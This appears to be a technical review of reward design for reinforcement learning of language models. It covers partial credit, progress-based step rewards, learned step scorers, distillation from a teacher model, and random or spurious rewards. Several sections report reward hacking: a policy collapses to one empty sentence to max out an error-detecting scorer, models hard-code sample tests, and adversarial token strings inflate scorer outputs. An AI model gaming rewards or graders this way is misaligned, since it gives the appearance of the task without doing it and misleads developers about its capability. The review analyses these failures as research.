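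This reward also gives a program credit for merely running, and relatively more than *Agnostics* does. GRPO's advantages don't change when a designer adds a constant to all rewards or multiplies them all by a positive constant, so only the relative distances between rewards matter. The reward for a program that compiles but passes no tests is 2/7 (29%) of the way from the worst reward to the best, compared with 20% for the Lua bonus.

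The models' starting ability probably explains much of the difference. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter X-Coder model solved about 60% of the problems in one version of LiveCodeBench. None of its failures there came from syntax errors, and only about 8% of its answers ran out of space before producing a complete program. When every program in a group compiles, they all receive the same credit for compiling, and subtracting the group average cancels it. Credit for something the model almost always does therefore has little effect, good or bad. The rest of the *X-Coder* reward depends on real test results. If the sample cases make up 2 of 20 tests, hard-coding them earns 0.5 out of 5.

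However, the inspection doesn't show whether the graded reward encouraged shortcuts. Wu, Li and colleagues looked at benchmark answers after training, and shortcuts may have been more or less common in the answers rewarded during training. They also didn't inspect a model trained on a binary reward, which might have hard-coded samples just as often.

### Scores that express doubt

The strongest argument for a graded reward comes from questions whose answers a simple program can't check. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model that had only been pretrained, on college exam questions from subjects such as medicine, law and economics. They removed the multiple-choice options, so the model had to answer in its own words. A second model, the verifier, checked whether the end of each answer matched an expert's reference answer.

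The binary reward was 1 if the verifier judged the model's answer to match the reference answer, and 0 if not. The soft reward was the probability that the verifier assigned to a match. The team also tried two rules that need no verifier. One checked whether the reference answer appeared in the model's answer. The other measured word overlap, which is the number of words the two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The table shows accuracy on 6,000 test questions after training with three related algorithms. The untrained model scored 15.0%.

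| Algorithm | Verifier's verdict | Verifier's probability | Reference appears in answer | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.3% | 31.2% | 24.2% | 20.3% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 30.0% | 26.3% | 16.6% |
| REINFORCE++ | 29.1% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 21.4% |

The soft verifier score did better than the binary verdict by 3.9 points with REINFORCE and by 1.9 points with RLOO. With REINFORCE++, the two did equally well, but the soft score did 1.5 points worse when the verifier had 72 billion parameters. On school mathematics, soft and binary scores did about equally well in every setting. Su and colleagues think this is because the verifier is nearly always certain whether two mathematical answers match, which makes the soft score almost binary.

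Word overlap is also a graded reward, but it did worse than the matching rule with every algorithm. It fails for much the same reason that a pass rate can. If the reference answer is "an increase in supply", the correct answer "more supply" scores 0.2, while the wrong answer "a decrease in supply" scores 0.33. With REINFORCE on school mathematics, training on word overlap lowered the model's score from 43.4% to 41.7%.

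The verifier's probability measures its confidence that an answer is correct, not how much of the answer is correct. If the verifier is 70% confident and samples its verdict from its own probabilities, as the paper describes, the binary reward has a 70% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0. The soft reward is always 0.7. Both have the same average, so training with the soft reward has the same goal but less noise. A pass rate changes the goal because it gives credit to programs that are certainly wrong.

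Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the test answers behind these gains and also supplied the training labels for the 7-billion-parameter verifier. A model trained with that verifier may therefore have partly learned what this grader accepts. Su and colleagues found that the grader agreed closely with GPT-4o, which makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule out errors that both graders share.

### Conditions for useful partial credit

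Partial credit helps most when a binary reward produces almost no signal. In the Manufactoria runs of *RL Grokking Recipe*, the model made no progress with the binary reward, and a graded warm-up made learning possible. But a very low average success rate isn't enough to show that a binary reward will produce too little signal. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' contest problems in Fortran in only 0.09% of its attempts (158 of about 172,000), so at most 3% of the groups of 32 attempts could have contained a correct program. The team added advice on Fortran to the prompt and trained the model with the binary reward alone. The reward was zero for the first several steps, but over the whole run 6.6% of the programs were correct, and the model's score on a separate benchmark rose from 0% to 15%.

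This was probably possible because the 5,369 training problems varied in difficulty, so the first successes could come from the easiest ones. The same approach failed to improve two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them. Partial credit is more likely to help models like these than the ones Li and colleagues trained.

The graded score also has to rank wrong answers by how close they are to a correct one, at least within a group. Before training, a designer can check this by sampling wrong answers to a few problems with known solutions and seeing whether the higher-scoring ones need smaller repairs. Li and colleagues instructed their judge to rate the size of the repair, from "small patch" to "rewrite". A score is more likely to pass this check if each part corresponds to something a correct answer needs. In the AIME experiment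 by Clay and colleagues, for example, the milestones followed the known solution. The tests for a programming contest problem, by contrast, usually all check the same program on different inputs, and a wrong method can pass most of them.

Finally, an answer that ignores the task must not earn more than an honest attempt. Whether a pass-rate reward meets this condition depends on the problem. If the correct output is "yes" in half of the tests, a program that always prints "yes" earns 0.5, far more than the Lua bonus. Running a few trivial programs against the tests before training would reveal such cases.

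If a designer can't tell whether these conditions hold, a staged reward is a reasonable compromise. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it did as well as the binary reward by the end of training, so using a graded reward for the first third seems to have done little harm even where it wasn't needed. But a staged reward works only if the model is still trying to solve the problems when the reward becomes binary. A model that always prints "0" by then would get no reward and could no longer learn from it.

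## Where should step-by-step rewards come from?

Writing milestones by hand, as Clay and colleagues did for a single AIME problem, isn't practical for a whole training set. A designer can instead sample continuations of an unfinished answer and count how many succeed, train a separate model to score steps, or use a stronger model as a teacher. How well each method works depends on the model being trained.

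### Progress measured by a second model

OpenAI's work on process supervision rewards correct steps, but a step can be correct without helping the model reach the answer, as when it restates the question. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards progress, defined as the change a step makes in the chance of reaching the right final answer. The paper measures this chance with a second model, the prover, which tries to complete the answer from just before the step and from just after it. If the prover succeeds in 30% of its attempts before the step and 50% after, the step's progress is +0.2.

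Let Q_μ(h) be the prover's success rate when it continues from the first h steps of an answer, and Q_π(h) the policy's own success rate from the same point. The score for step h is

Q_π(h) + α · [Q_μ(h) − Q_μ(h − 1)]

where α sets the weight of progress. During training, the final result of the answer serves as a rough estimate of Q_π(h), so the score amounts to the usual outcome reward plus a bonus for progress.

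Each step gets a bonus only for its own progress. If the algorithm also credited a step with all the progress that came later, as the step-level GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does with its scores, the intermediate terms would cancel, leaving only the final result minus the prover's success rate before the step. That rate is the same whichever step the policy takes next, so the prover would no longer affect which steps training favours.

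For a similar reason, the prover can't be a copy of the policy. The policy's success rate before a step doesn't depend on which step comes next, so progress measured with the policy itself favours, on average, the same steps as the outcome reward. Using it may make the updates less noisy, but it doesn't change their average direction.

A useful prover's success rate must also differ between the steps that the policy might take. Suppose the policy takes a useful step half of the time and restates the question the other half. It then solves the problem in 10% of attempts after the useful step and 2% after the restatement, so its chance before either step is 6%. An expert prover might solve the problem 99% of the time after either step, and a hopeless one 0.1% of the time. Both give the two steps practically the same score, so neither adds anything to the outcome reward.

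A weak policy can be turned into a better prover by giving it K attempts from each point and counting a success if any of them is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ

For the weak policy in the example, this gives:

| Attempts K | Success after useful step | Success before the step | Success after restating | Progress of useful step (points) | Progress of restating (points) |
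|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% | +4.0 | −4.0 |
| 4 | 34.4% | 21.9% | 7.8% | +12.5 | −14.2 |
| 16 | 81.5% | 62.8% | 27.6% | +18.6 | −35.2 |
| 256 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Giving the prover four attempts more than triples the gap between its success rates after the two steps, from 8 points to 27. With 256 attempts, it nearly always succeeds after either step, so the gap almost disappears. With a stronger policy, this happens after far fewer attempts. If its success rates after the two steps were 90% and 60%, four attempts would shrink the gap from 30 points to less than 3.

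Setlur and colleagues prove a general version of this for tabular policies. The guaranteed improvement from one update grows with the variance of the prover's progress scores across the steps the policy is likely to take. Razin and colleagues' theory similarly links learning speed to reward variance. The guaranteed improvement shrinks if the steps that help the prover differ from those that help the policy. A best-of-K prover always ranks steps in the same order as the policy, because its success rate, 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ, rises with the policy's success rate, Q. When the policy's success rates are no higher than about 1/K, this prover also raises the variance roughly in proportion to K². But if the policy never succeeds, the best-of-K success rate is zero for every K.

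The experiments used Google's Gemma models, fine-tuned on mathematics problems. To avoid sampling at every step during RL, the team sampled continuations beforehand and trained a verifier on them to predict progress. Adding the predicted progress to the outcome reward raised test accuracy by more than 7% over the outcome reward alone, for both a 2-billion- and a 9-billion-parameter policy, and training was about six times faster.

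The best prover in these RL runs was the fine-tuned 2B model, even for the 9B policy. Both policies became stronger than this prover within a few updates, so a prover can be useful even if it is weaker than the policy. The evidence for best-of-K provers comes from a search experiment, not from these runs. In that experiment, the verifier selected which of the model's partial answers to continue, and best-of-4 worked better for the 2B model than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

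Later results were less favourable. The policy never solved Prakash and Buvanesh's hard graph task, and it learned nothing from progress rewards there, even with provers that could solve most of the graphs.

### What continuations cost

The sixfold speed-up is measured in training iterations, so it leaves out the continuations that Setlur and colleagues sampled to train their verifier. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training methods by everything each method generates. They did 1,668 runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters, and wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study. They tested step-level rewards on four of the models, all from the Qwen family, with the number of tokens held equal.

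To compute its main step-level reward, the team cuts each answer at five fixed points and has the policy write four continuations from each cut. A segment's credit is the success rate of continuations from its end minus the success rate of those from its start. The team adds this credit to the usual GRPO advantage. If the cuts are evenly spaced, an average continuation is half as long as the answer, so the twenty continuations use as many tokens as ten more answers. Continuations would then make up ten elevenths, or 91%, of all generated tokens, which matches the team's measurement.

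On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the step-level reward led plain GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed only 50 updates with continuations, compared with 584 without them. With the same number of tokens, the step-level reward ended 14.3 points behind. The team then repeated the comparison with twelve new pairs of runs and varied the number of continuations. The last three columns of the table show the difference from plain GRPO in percentage points.

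| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates within budget | At equal updates | At equal tokens | At equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The losses are smaller at equal training time because continuations take little time for their length. The hardware generates them in large batches, and the model never trains on them.

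Part of the 14-point deficit comes from the setup. A limit of 380 tokens cut off 73% of the model's answers at the start of training, so in every run, some updates went toward teaching the model to finish within the limit. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit was 6.6 points when both methods used the same number of tokens. In a further study with the 768-token limit, Singh and colleagues trained with step-level rewards for the same amount of time as with plain GRPO. The model was 3.3 points behind with four continuations per cut and 1.1 points behind with one, a gap that could be due to chance. None of the four variants they tried did better than plain GRPO.

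The loss varied with the base model, but the differences are weak evidence about the effect of capability. At equal tokens, the loss rose with model size, from 8.0 points on Qwen3-0.6B to 9.1 on Qwen3-1.7B and 10.0 on Qwen3-4B, but each number comes from only three pairs of runs, and the error ranges overlap widely. Changing the length limit for Qwen2.5-1.5B changed the loss much more than switching between the Qwen3 models did.

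Step-level credit should help most when a model rarely succeeds, and none of these models was in that position. On a slightly easier set of problems, the predicted success rate averaged about 40% for both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, and a binary reward already gives such models plenty to learn from. When a model rarely succeeds, nearly all of its own continuations will fail too. It is therefore hard to justify using the policy's own continuations to assign step-level credit in either case.

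A separate prover might still be worthwhile, since Singh and colleagues tested only continuations by the policy. They also tried replacing continuations with a simple regression that predicts success from the policy's internal activations. At equal tokens, one version of this reward finished 0.7 points ahead of plain GRPO and another finished 0.4 points behind. At equal training time, both were slightly behind. The regression explained only about a quarter of the variation in success rates, so a better predictor might perform better.

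Choosing prompts more carefully worked better than scoring steps. In each iteration, the team predicted the policy's success rate on 24 candidate prompts, then trained on the six with predicted rates closest to 50% and two others picked at random. With the same number of tokens, this selection beat plain GRPO by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it made no significant difference for the other four models on the same set of problems.

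This gain depended on the base model. It appeared mostly where the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidate prompts, so that choosing prompts near 50% meant choosing easier ones. This pattern held in five of six tests the team planned in advance. The selection also raised the share of groups with both right and wrong answers by 8 to 19 points, even where accuracy didn't improve, so having more mixed groups is not enough to make a model learn faster. The gain is modest, since plain GRPO came within half a point of it when the team doubled the initial learning rate.

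### Learned step scorers

A trained scorer makes step-level feedback easy to get because it only has to read the answer. But the policy may learn to raise the score without solving the problem. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack* with two public scorers for mathematical reasoning. Skywork's scorer estimates the chance of success after each step, and they used its estimate for the last step as the reward. Qwen's scorer looks for the first error, so they used the lowest score of any step. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME problems and gave no reward for a correct final answer.

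With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which received the maximum reward because it contains no mistake.

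A reward for avoiding errors encourages models of any strength to leave out the mathematics, because an answer with no mathematics in it never contains an error. The incentive is strongest for weak models. The chance of a mistake grows with each step, so they hardly ever finish a long solution without one. But even a model that gets 99% of its steps right makes a mistake in about 10% of ten-step solutions, so it would earn more by not attempting the problem, unless the final answer also counts.

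Training with the Skywork scorer produced long solutions that looked sophisticated but were wrong. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to a second set of AIME problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Since the untrained model scored 0.246, wording accounted for 43% of the gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions usually changed a score by less than 0.1, at least with a larger Skywork scorer, so the model had probably learned wording that the scorer overrates. The other 57% of the gain isn't evidence of better mathematics either, because accuracy stayed close to zero during training.

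The team also attacked the scorers directly, by searching for strings of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. For the small Skywork scorer, a string of 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked almost as well on problems that the search hadn't used. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer's average rose by at most about 0.07. The Qwen scorer seemed the safest, because no string raised its average on the flawed solutions used in the search.

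Yet in RL, the policy gamed the Qwen scorer completely. Adding a string to a flawed solution doesn't remove its errors, but a policy can avoid errors by leaving out the solution. A scorer's resistance to added strings is therefore poor evidence that it is safe to train on.

These were unusually bad conditions for a step scorer. The policy could solve almost none of the problems, so it had hardly any legitimate way to get a high score, and its reward came only from the scorer. Setlur and colleagues also used a learned verifier, but they combined it with the outcome reward, and accuracy went up. Tiwari and colleagues trained only one policy, so their results can't show whether a stronger base model would have learned more mathematics or just found the scorer's loopholes sooner.

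One possible remedy is to train the scorer on harder cases. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proposes having one model corrupt correct steps while the scorer learns to detect the corruption. Another possible remedy is to combine step scores with outcome rewards. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), lists one such method, PURE, among those that suppress gaming. PURE bases its step credit on the lowest score, but that rule can't be enough by itself, because the collapse with the Qwen scorer happened under it.

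### A stronger model as teacher

A stronger model can also provide feedback on every token, based on how its probabilities differ from the policy's. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, recommend this when problems with checkable answers are scarce. They used these problems to train a larger model, Qwen3-8B, by GRPO with a binary reward, instead of training a small model on them directly. They then transferred the larger model's behaviour to the student, Qwen3-1.7B, in two stages.

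In the first stage, the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on answers that the teacher wrote. In the second, the student writes the answers itself, and each token earns the reward

r = β · log(π_T / π_S)

where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to that token, and β is a scaling constant. Take β = 1. A token that the teacher would choose 50% of the time and the student 10% of the time earns +1.61. A token with a probability of 0.1% under the teacher and 20% under the student earns −5.30. Sampled continuations provide no information when they all fail, but this reward gives the student feedback on every token even if it never solves a problem.

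Both stages are necessary because the student is at first unlikely to produce many of the teacher's answers. In the second stage, a token that the teacher favours earns a reward only if the student samples it. The first stage makes such tokens more likely by training the student directly on the teacher's answers. The student can't learn from those answers how to recover from its own mistakes, so it learns this in the second stage. Leaving out the first stage lowered the student's score on MATH by 1.7 points, and leaving out the second lowered it by 3.3.

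This reward doesn't have the loophole the policy found in the Qwen scorer. Averaged over the student's own answers, the total reward is never above zero, and it reaches zero only if the student matches the teacher exactly. A student that wrote one empty sentence and stopped would score badly, because a teacher that normally goes on to solve the problem would assign a tiny probability to stopping there. But the student would learn any trick the teacher had picked up from flaws in its own reward.

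The table shows the student's accuracy on MATH for different uses of the same set of problems. "Transfer" means both stages.

| Training | MATH |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% |
| Longer GRPO on the student, with about four times the compute | 76.1% |
| Transfer from the 8B teacher without RL | 71.5% |
| Transfer from the 8B teacher after SFT on a larger model's answers | 76.9% |
| GRPO on the 8B teacher, then transfer | 79.3% |
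| GRPO on a 14B teacher, then transfer | 78.6% |
| GRPO on the 8B teacher with half of the problems, then transfer | 75.4% |
| The same, then GRPO on the student with the other half | 78.5% |

Each score has a standard error of about one point from the choice of test questions, which doesn't include differences between training runs. The teacher route beat direct GRPO by 3.4 points, about three times the standard error of that difference. Extra compute doesn't explain the gain, because the route with the 8B teacher used about as much compute as the longer GRPO run on the student. The size of the teacher doesn't explain it either, since transfer from the 8B model without RL did worse than direct GRPO.

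The last two rows show that a binary reward can still help the student after transfer. Training on the second half of the problems raised its score from 75.4% to 78.5%. Repeating the first half for the same number of updates raised it only to 75.7%, so the gain came from the new problems. Sang and colleagues conclude that transfer makes the student easier to train with a binary reward. That may be true, but the student also started this stage with everything it had learned from the teacher. Using all the problems on the teacher and none on the student did at least as well, at 79.3%, though the difference from 78.5% is within the error.

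The results ranked in the same order in two other model families. With a Llama student of 8 billion parameters and a teacher of 70 billion, direct GRPO reached 59.8% on MATH, transfer from the teacher without RL 55.4%, and transfer from the teacher after RL 62.1%. Sang and colleagues attribute the Llama student's smaller gain to its greater capacity, which they say left it less room to improve. However, it scored much lower than the Qwen student, and the difference between the two gains is within the error. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student reached 87.9% with direct GRPO and 91.2% after transfer from a 32-billion-parameter teacher trained by RL.

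Taking step-by-step rewards from a teacher is therefore a good choice for a small model if a larger model with the same tokenizer is available. Developers training their strongest model don't have that option. Sang and colleagues came closest to that situation when they used a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained by GRPO, to teach a student of the same size. The student reached 76.5%, within error of the 75.9% from direct GRPO.

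## How accurate must the reward be if the base model is strong?

Every checker makes some mistakes. Their average effect depends on how much more often a right answer earns the reward than a wrong one does:

J = P(reward | right) − P(reward | wrong)

If a checker gives the wrong verdict on a random 5% of answers, it rewards 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. J, the difference between these two rates, is then 0.9, and training still favours right answers. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about whether an answer is right, and below 0 it favours wrong answers. The same error rate does less harm to a strong model, because more of its rewarded answers are right.

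Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that one model's mathematics score rose by more than 20 points when they assigned rewards at random, even though such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

### Gains from a coin flip

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Shao and colleagues trained it with GRPO using five binary rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. It solved 49.4% of them before RL.

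| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that the base model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The correct reward raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. But for Llama models and OLMo2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, random and incorrect rewards nearly always left scores flat or lowered them. The OLMo2 models improved significantly only with the correct reward. On the 2025 AIME, the correct reward was clearly better even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the other rewards changed its score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

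Shao and colleagues argue that training made the model write Python code in more of its answers, something it already did often and well. Before RL, 65.0% of its answers contained code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with the random reward, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code.

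The team tested this explanation by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." That raised its score by 15.0 points, to 64.4%, without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model did worse with code than with ordinary language. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" helped the Qwen2.5-Math models but did little for the others.

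Code can't explain all of the gains, however. When Shao and colleagues restricted the format reward to answers without Python, it stopped helping, but the incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score just as much under that restriction as before. They suggest that training also reduced repetition. Many of the wrong labels were close to the right answers, so they could reinforce reasoning that was mostly sound.

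### How random rewards can push in one direction

Under a random reward, every answer has an expected advantage of zero, so the reward itself doesn't push the policy in any direction on average. This holds even if most of the rewarded answers are right, because then most of the penalized ones are right too. Shao and colleagues trace the policy's shift to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch of answers can move the policy.

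Suppose clipping takes effect once a token's probability has changed by 20%. If the probability starts at 0.1, rewards stop pushing it up at 0.12 and penalties stop pushing it down at 0.08. If it starts at 0.9, penalties stop at 0.72, but rewards never reach their limit of 1.08 because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits penalties but not rewards for very common tokens, so these tokens tend to become more common. When the team removed clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve performance, and individual runs got better or worse by chance.

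This explanation is disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), describes a competing view in which the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything and the gains depend on the model's strength, whether or not it is a Qwen model. The review considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping.

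*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports large gains without clipping, using a reward based on an answer's format and length rather than its correctness. This reward isn't random, so the result shows only that a model can improve without either clipping or correct labels.

### Did the test questions leak?

Qwen models may have seen the test problems in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none and answered 2.0% correctly.

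This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this leakage explains the gains from random rewards by training the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. Only correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The team concludes that random rewards merely help the model retrieve memorized answers.

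But the new problems differ from MATH-500 in the skill they test as well as in leakage. They require evaluating a long expression to several decimal places rather than solving a competition problem, and the model may have had no useful habit there for training to amplify. The AIME 2025 result is similarly ambiguous because those problems are both newer and harder. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it couldn't have done by repeating stored answers.

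*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network and identifies layers that it links to retrieving stored answers. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. A model that had become better at reasoning would produce the same pattern, so this test can't show that leakage caused the gains.

### Model-task alignment

A better test would use problems that haven't leaked but that the model can already solve fairly often. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for such tasks. They measured how well a model's abilities match a task, which they call "model-task alignment", by the model's pass@k on the test task before RL. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics or logic puzzles with different rewards.

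The Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge, met both conditions. Both models had a high pass@k on them, and neither ever completed a truncated question word for word. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model and task | Alignment | Before RL | Correct reward | Random | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
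| Qwen, MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | Strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | Strong | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen, BBH (varied reasoning) | Weak | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic (logic puzzles) | Weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, Operation | Strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama, Counterfactual | Strong | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 |
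| Llama, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |

Qwen's score on Operation nearly doubled with random rewards, so leakage isn't necessary for such gains. Writing code isn't necessary either, because Llama also improved on Operation with random rewards and wrote no code there before or after training. But Llama gained only 8.8 points. Scores on Operation come in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests that it has 250 questions. If so, the gain is barely larger than the sampling error of about 8.3 points.

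The evidence that alignment is the deciding factor is less consistent. Incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores on Counterfactual, where alignment was supposedly strong, and random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic, where alignment was weak. Wu, Wang and colleagues also state no cut-off for sorting the tasks. They count BBH as weakly aligned for Qwen, although Qwen scored higher on it in a single attempt than on Operation. A designer could therefore use pass@k as a rough warning sign but not as a precise test.

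Alignment also affected how well the models learned from incomplete rewards. Qwen trained only by penalizing wrong answers reached 68.7% on MATH-500, close to the 71.0% from ordinary RL. On SynLogic, the same method left Qwen at 1.5%, while training only on its right answers raised it to 24.8% and ordinary RL raised it to 42.6%. Penalizing wrong answers is enough if most of the remaining probability is on good answers, but a model that rarely succeeds has to learn from its few successes.

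The correct reward did best on every task in the table. A strong base model may improve with an inaccurate reward, but much less than it would with a correct one. Qwen's improvement on MATH-500 with random rewards was 55% of its improvement with correct rewards.

### The choice of training prompts

The result also depends on the prompts. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied prompts from real chatbot conversations. With the mathematics problems, the model's scores rose on MATH and AMC, two sets of competition problems. With the varied prompts, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. Its entropy jumped at the first step, meaning its answers became less predictable.

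Similar experiments on OLMo 3 started from a version that had already been through SFT. Random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts lowered its GSM8K score from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three abilities collapsed.

Clay and colleagues explain that training on a narrow set of prompts sharpens whatever the model already tends to do on them, which helps if the model tends to be right and hurts if it tends to be wrong. This fits Qwen, but OLMo 3 already solved 86% of GSM8K problems, and sharpening should have preserved that accuracy. Perhaps the training problems were harder than those in GSM8K, so training amplified bad habits. A model with a high success rate on a test can still be harmed by a meaningless reward.

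The comparison also leaves the cause uncertain, because the narrow and broad sets differ in both subject and size. Training repeats each prompt far more often with 100 prompts than with 10,000. Clay and colleagues think this repetition drives the model towards its existing habits, but they would need to train on 10,000 mathematics problems or 100 varied prompts to separate the effects of subject and size.

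### Few examples, wrong labels and no labels

Many designers have only a few checked problems, unreliable labels or no labels at all. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied all three situations with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so differences between the models can't come from problems that one of them never solved.

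The first setting used only eight training problems. The table shows the results for mathematics. Gains are in points, measured when the training reward first came within 1% of its maximum.

| Model | Steps to that point | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

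Llama reached nearly full reward fastest but improved least on new problems. Rahman and colleagues infer that it memorized the eight answers while the Qwen models kept learning methods that transfer. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen models had not. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 3.0% on MATH-500 before RL, so much of its gain here may have come from learning to present its answers properly.

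In the second setting, the team replaced the correct labels of some problems with the model's most common wrong answer. Most models did almost as well with 30% wrong labels as with none. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with 70% wrong labels. Llama got worse when 50% or more of the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph problems, which are probably rare in its pretraining data.

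Tolerating 70% wrong labels is less strange than it sounds. Let γ be the share of wrong labels and m the share of a model's wrong answers that match the wrong label. If the model succeeds equally often on every problem, then

J = (1 − γ) − γm

With γ = 0.7 and m = 0.3, J is 0.09, so right answers still earn rewards slightly more often than wrong ones. This happens because a wrong label rewards only one of many possible mistakes. J becomes negative only when γ exceeds 1/(1 + m), which is 77% in this example and 50% if the model always makes the same mistake.

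This calculation applies to what a model learns across problems. A model can also memorize the label of each problem, in which case wrong labels teach it wrong answers. Llama seems to have memorized labels in mathematics, since its training reward rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong.

In the third setting, the reward came from the model's own answers. Rewarding agreement with the majority helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematics pretraining. On science problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it learned to give the same answer every time. Rewarding the model's confidence in its answers led to collapse in every case.

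### How a weak starting model became a strong one

Rahman and colleagues found that faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning supports the final answer, was a better predictor of which models learn from weak supervision than variety in the answers. Variety failed as a predictor because Llama's answers varied more than Qwen's. In mathematics, a language model judged that many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them.

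They then tried to change this in Llama3.2-3B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. They pretrained one copy further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. Each copy then went through SFT on the same 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or only final solutions. Finally, they ran RL with eight problems, with 70% of the labels wrong, or with majority voting.

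The model did best in all three settings after further pretraining followed by SFT on reasoning traces. After SFT on reasoning traces alone, it improved modestly in the eight-problem and majority-voting settings, but not with 70% wrong labels. After further pretraining and SFT on final solutions, it improved slightly with the wrong labels and not at all in the other two settings. The ordinary instruction-tuned version didn't improve in any setting.

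The experiment is good evidence that training before RL, rather than something fixed about the Llama family, determines how much a model can learn from a poor reward, but it is weaker evidence that faithfulness is the cause. SFT on reasoning traces made the reasoning more faithful, but it also used almost four times as many tokens as SFT on solutions and taught the model to write longer answers. The further pretraining might have included some of the test problems, although the model also improved on science problems. The experiment covered only one model and one training subject.

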